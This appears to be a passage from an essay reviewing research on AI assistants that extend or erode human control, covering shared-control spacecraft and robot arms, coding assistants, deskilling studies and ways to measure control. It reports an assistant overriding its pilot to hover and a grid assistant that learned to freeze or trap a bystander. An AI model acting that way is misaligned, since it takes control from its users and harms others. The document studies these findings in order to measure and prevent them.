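In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) tested an empowerment-based assistant with people, the first such test they knew of. Twenty people steered a simulated spacecraft to a landing site, sharing control of the thrusters with a software copilot that didn't have the site's location. One copilot learned from rewards for landing. The other also got a bonus for reaching states from which ten random continuations would leave the craft in widely spread positions, a rough stand-in for empowerment. Each person played 50 games with each copilot. They landed in 33% of games with the copilot trained with the bonus and 17% with the other.

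Participants' comments suggest that the better copilot slowed and steadied the craft but gave them less control over the side thrusters. So they gained control over the outcome at the expense of control over individual movements. They rated their control at 4.7 out of 7 with this copilot and 3.6 with the other, but the difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of questions. When the bonus weighed too heavily in training, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. A hovering craft has many possible futures, but the pilot can't choose the ones that involve landing.

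Du and colleagues also simulated a person trapped by four blocks, with an assistant that could move the blocks. An assistant that inferred the person's goal from their movements always succeeded when it had to choose between two candidate goals, one of them correct. When any cell could be the goal, it succeeded half the time, because it sometimes put a block on the goal. The empowerment-based assistant always succeeded, but the person took 4.8 steps on average instead of 2.6. Inferring a person's goal can therefore help them more than keeping their options open, but it can help them less if the inference is wrong.

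Robot arms for people with disabilities show a more practical use of macros. An arm with seven joints can make many movements, but a joystick has only two axes, so the user usually switches between modes: one to move the hand sideways, another to raise and turn it, and so on. Losey, Jeon and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots*, replaced the modes with a learned mapping

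a = φ(z,c)

where z is the joystick position, c is the context, such as where the arm is, and a is the movement of all seven joints. Pushing the stick forward might stab a piece of tofu when the fork is above it and reach for the plate when it isn't. At any instant the user can command only a two-dimensional slice of what the arm could do, so an ideal user would lose options. Actual users gained.

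In one experiment, eleven people made a mock apple pie with the arm. They finished sooner and used the joystick less than when they controlled the hand directly, but had no clear preference between the two methods. In another, ten people cut tofu and assembled a dessert. They were fastest when the learned mapping was combined with help from the robot, which guessed their goal and assisted them towards it. Two disabled men with years of experience using robot arms then tried the combination over a video link. Each took more than five minutes to make the dessert with his usual kind of control, and less than two with the combination. Two people are too few to establish an average, but the difference is large, and the arm is meant for users like them.

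One of them was unsure at first what the joystick directions meant, but found them intuitive after a minute or two. In a separate test, ten other people watched the robot make a few movements and indicated which way they would push the stick for each. Mappings fitted using these answers and some general assumptions about what people expect made the arm easier to control. The tool did part of the learning that users of a macro normally have to do.

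The arm has two weaknesses that matter for counting options. First, the mapping covers only movements like those in its training, which came from at most 20 minutes of demonstrations. For a new task, the user has to remember how to use the old controls and go back to them. Second, when simulated users changed their minds about which of two cups they wanted, the robot could get stuck. Once it was confident about the first cup, no joystick position led away from it. Losey and colleagues fixed this by training the mapping to keep a wider spread of movements available. Even without the fix, the arm would have scored well in any test where people stuck to one goal.

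Newer systems let the robot do more of the work. In a demonstration of *Assistron* (2026), which adds shared control to a ready-made robot model, the robot ran by itself more than half the time. But the person had to step in to hold a pen directly above a cup and to help the robot back away from a drawer. The share of time a person spends steering is therefore a poor measure of their control, since a few seconds of steering may decide the result. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) tested another method with 12 people in three scenes, one of them unlike anything in its training. Users spent less time steering by hand, and 11 of the 12 preferred the method to the alternatives, including steering everything themselves.

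Handing the intermediate choices to an assistant also hides them from the user. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) compared several ways of giving visual or audio feedback about a robot's guess at the user's goal with shared control that gave no feedback and with fully manual control. In both a shelving task and a sorting task, 22 of 25 people preferred a version with feedback. Most chose the richer display for shelving, but the sparser one was the most popular for sorting. So people want to know what the machine is about to do, but how much detail helps them depends on the task.

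### Writing the predictable part

Ellis and colleagues trained a coding assistant that writes the predictable stretch of a program and leaves the next real choice to the programmer. Each suggestion also acts as a macro, because the programmer can accept a whole sequence of keystrokes with one keystroke.

Besides the study with 18 people, Ellis and colleagues ran a simulation in which one language model played the programmer and another the assistant. The simulated programmer could write only about ten words or symbols at a time and had up to 50 turns for each of 554 problems. Assistants trained with the stopping rule raised the share of problems solved by an average of 192% compared with assistants trained on the same programs without the rule. They also did better on a score that falls as the programmer has to read and write more text.

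How much choice is left to the programmer depends on where the assistant stops. In the simulation, the training stretches had to have a likelihood of at least 80%, while in the study with people the threshold was one in sixteen. A stretch that just meets the lower threshold can contain 4 bits of choice, as much as picking one of 16 equally likely continuations. The programmer can still reject it, but they have to notice that it makes a choice for them. An assistant that stops sooner hides fewer choices but saves less typing.

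Neither the study with people nor the simulation shows whether the assistant widens the range of programs people can write. Testing that would require asking people to write a variety of programs, including unusual ones where the likely continuation is wrong.

### Shortcuts people don't take up and menus that move

Software offered macros and shortcuts long before it included AI, but people don't use everything they are offered. In the Word study, the average participant used only about half of the functions they knew. An assistant that counted every shortcut as part of a person's repertoire could be badly wrong about how that person works.

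One reason may be that people have to put in the effort to learn a shortcut before it saves them any, as with the command that took 60 bits to learn. They also have to remember it between uses, and they will probably forget a shortcut for a yearly report by the next year.

An adaptive menu avoids the need for learning by moving likely commands to where the person can reach them easily. But it can also undo learning, because the person may no longer know where a command is after it moves. More accurate prediction would make up for some of this, but rarely needed commands are hard to predict and easy to lose track of.

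So it seems safer for an assistant to add a shortcut beside the existing route than to replace it. People who don't learn the shortcut then lose only a little screen space and attention. On the grid, the equivalent choice was between adding the macros and taking away the single moves, and even adding the macros did some harm to people with a low β.

### Teaching a strategy instead of supplying one

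An assistant can also teach people a way to organise their own decisions, which they can keep using without it. In *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021) had a computer work out good planning strategies and then demonstrate them to people.

In the first experiment, 168 people planned routes for an aeroplane among airports with hidden profits and losses. They could reveal an airport's value for a fee. Values varied most at the ten final destinations, so the best strategy was to inspect these first, settle on a good one and only then look for a path to it. One group saw ten demonstrations of this two-level strategy. The others watched demonstrations on a smaller map, got feedback on a smaller map, or practised on their own. Everyone then did 15 trials without help. The first group averaged 204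 points per trial, compared with 177 for those who practised on their own. Neither of the other kinds of teaching did better than practice.

The comparison is a little unfair to the other tutors, because only the two-level strategy came with demonstrations on the full-sized map. The method was designed to handle problems of that size. Splitting the problem into a destination and a path made it small enough for the computer to solve, while the older methods could only handle miniature versions.

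In the second experiment, conditions didn't suit the macro. Every route now passed through an airport with a one in ten chance of a loss of 1,500. The right strategy was to choose a destination, check the risky airport on the way, and switch to another destination if the loss was there.

| What people saw before the test | Average score |
|---|---|
| The strategy with switching | −27 |
| The strategy without switching | −94 |
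| No demonstration | −103 |
| Feedback on a smaller problem | −108 |

People who learned the rigid version did not do significantly better than people who had learned nothing. This fits Sutton, Precup and Singh's result on interruption, that much of the value of a stored plan can lie in knowing when to abandon it. A computer using the flexible strategy averages 51 points in this task, so the demonstrations closed only about half the gap between the untrained score and the computer's. Consul and colleagues tested people immediately after teaching them and on the same kind of problem, so the results don't show how long people remember the strategy or whether they would recognise another situation that calls for it.

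### What happens to the person's own skill

Most assistants supply answers instead of teaching strategies. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested how this affects people's own ability. Participants solved fraction problems, and about half, chosen at random, had a chatbot beside the page that had the answer to each problem. After about a dozen problems the chatbot disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more.

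In the first experiment, people who had used the chatbot solved 57% of the last three problems, and people who had worked alone solved 74%. The chatbot users also skipped more problems (20% compared with 11%). But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and a weak participant in the chatbot group could pass that test by copying. The second experiment, with 585 people after exclusions, is more reliable because it selected participants by a test before the chatbot appeared. The gap was smaller, with chatbot users solving 71% and the others 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

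People's later results varied with how they had used the chatbot. Those who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, those who asked for hints or explanations 76%, and those who didn't use it 89%. People chose how to use it, so the most confident may have chosen not to use it at all. But all the groups had done about equally well on the initial test, which is evidence against a large difference in skill at the start.

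Part of this reflects missed practice rather than lost skill. The control group had just worked through 11 or 12 problems by themselves, while many of the others had copied answers. Someone who uses a macro for a task they never intend to do by hand loses nothing by missing that practice, unless they turn out to need the skill later or need it to notice when the macro goes wrong.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, used a simpler kind of help. Their 124 participants arranged six objects according to five clues, and two of the three groups could give up a fraction of a point for an AI hint about where one object belonged. Between the first stage and the last, when nobody had help, the number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with the larger deduction per hint, and 1.32 in the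 group with the smaller deduction. The difference between the group without AI and the group with the smaller deduction is suggestive but fell short of the usual standard of significance.

For measuring options, the more useful result is how well performance with the tool predicted performance without it. On average, predictions from the assisted stage were 0.22 objects a minute too high for people who had asked for help and 0.15 too low for people who hadn't. An assistant that estimated people's abilities from their work with it would therefore overestimate those who relied on it most. Ability improved more among people who spent more of their time on each puzzle working alone before asking. Once the analysis accounted for this, the number of requests made no clear difference.

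Evidence about skills people already have is thinner. The best-known case is a colonoscopy study reviewed in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). After hospitals introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors found adenomas (growths) in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. But the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of the doctors' performance didn't clearly fall. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of 26,811 Chinese students whose homework marks rose and exam marks fell after they took up AI. It also describes a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues that found an immediate benefit and no later loss. The experiments support the fairly narrow conclusion that people who get answers instead of working them out learn less from that session.

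According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), assistants designed to hold back answers or ask guiding questions can prevent the drop in later performance, but research hasn't yet shown that people end up performing better than they would with no AI. Taught strategies, such as those in the aeroplane task, are therefore a clearer example of a tool improving what people can do without it.

### When the provider withdraws the macro

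Unlike a chunk that a person has learned, a macro depends on whoever runs the assistant, who may change what it does, raise the price or switch it off. Suppose the person on the grid can always reach the 16 nearby cells, but can reach the other 76 only on the 95% of days when the service works. For an ideal user, goal-attainment power falls only from 6.52 to 6.40 bits.

That seems a small penalty for one day in twenty without macros. The measure adds up the chance of reaching each goal separately, so it gives the same figure whether macros fail one at a time or all together. The difference matters to the person, who can often do something else when only one macro fails. If they are out of practice with the single moves, they also lose some of the 16 cells during an outage. An estimate should include a second figure for what the person can do on a day when the whole service is down.

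### People near the user

An assistant can also extend one person's options by reducing someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on a grid of five by five cells with walls and movable boxes. The assistant learned to help the user. The researchers measured the loss to the bystander as

D = J(reference) − J(assistant)

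where J adds up the bystander's effective empowerment over time, and the reference is an assistant that acts at random. A positive D means that the bystander's actions have less effect on what happens next than they would beside the random assistant. The table shows how often this happened in 100 random layouts for each kind of assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
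|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The figures count any loss to the bystander, however small, so an assistant that helped the bystander as often as it harmed them would also score about 50%. Most of the figures are therefore not alarming in themselves, but the last row is. There, the goal-inferring assistant learned to freeze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user. The other assistant could also freeze the bystander but seldom gained from doing so, probably because its estimate of the user's empowerment already accounted for a bystander who moves at random.

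In other layouts, the assistant stood on the cell the bystander was trying to reach, or left the bystander shut in a corner because the user never needed to go there. This happened without the assistant aiming to harm anyone. The same could happen in an office with a shared calendar or few meeting rooms, where one person's "book the best slot" macro uses up slots that others need.

Yang and colleagues tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment, the new one increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. Heitzig and Potham's proposed objective also combines the power of everyone affected, so someone has to decide how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

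### Telling the person's control from the assistant's

A person gets more done whether a good assistant helps them or an assistant takes over, so success rates don't distinguish the two cases. Users' approval isn't a reliable guide either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them.

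Changing the goal distinguishes an assistant that follows the person's instructions from one that always produces the usual result. Suppose there are four possible results, and people ordinarily want the same one 85% of the time. An assistant that always produces that result succeeds 85% of the time, so one that follows instructions with 80% reliability looks slightly worse. If an experimenter now assigns the four goals at random, the first assistant succeeds 25% of the time and the second still succeeds 80% of the time. The mutual information between the assigned goal and the result is 0 bits for the first and 0.96 bits for the second. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the landing site moved from game to game and the copilot couldn't see it, so their result is decent evidence that the pilots themselves gained.

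The goal should also change partway through, as it did for the simulated users with the two cups. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) describes a similar protocol in which people steer a robot towards one of three objects on a desk, keeping to their choice in one condition and hesitating and going back and forth in another. The protocol also records how far the robot's commands point away from the person's. Some disagreement is harmless, because the robot has to correct the person's commands to steady a shaky hand, but disagreement that persists after the person has changed their mind is a sign that the assistant has taken control.

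Interruption tests whether the person can stop the assistant and carry on from where it stopped. An experimenter could halt a macro at a random point, ask the person to finish by hand, and compare them with people who did the whole task by hand. If the person does much worse, the macro has made choices that they needed to know about. With a coding assistant, the experimenter might ask the programmer to change one requirement in a program that the assistant half wrote.

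Finally, the experimenter can take the tool away. This test needs a measurement before people get the tool and a comparison group that practises without it, as in the second fractions experiment, because otherwise ordinary learning hides the loss. Repeating the test some weeks later would show whether the effect lasts. But failing this test doesn't make a tool bad. The robot arm would fail it completely, because without the arm the two men need someone else's help to eat. With it they decide what goes on the fork and when, so it extends their options for as long as they have it. For them, the test shows how much they would lose if the arm broke or its maker stopped supporting it.
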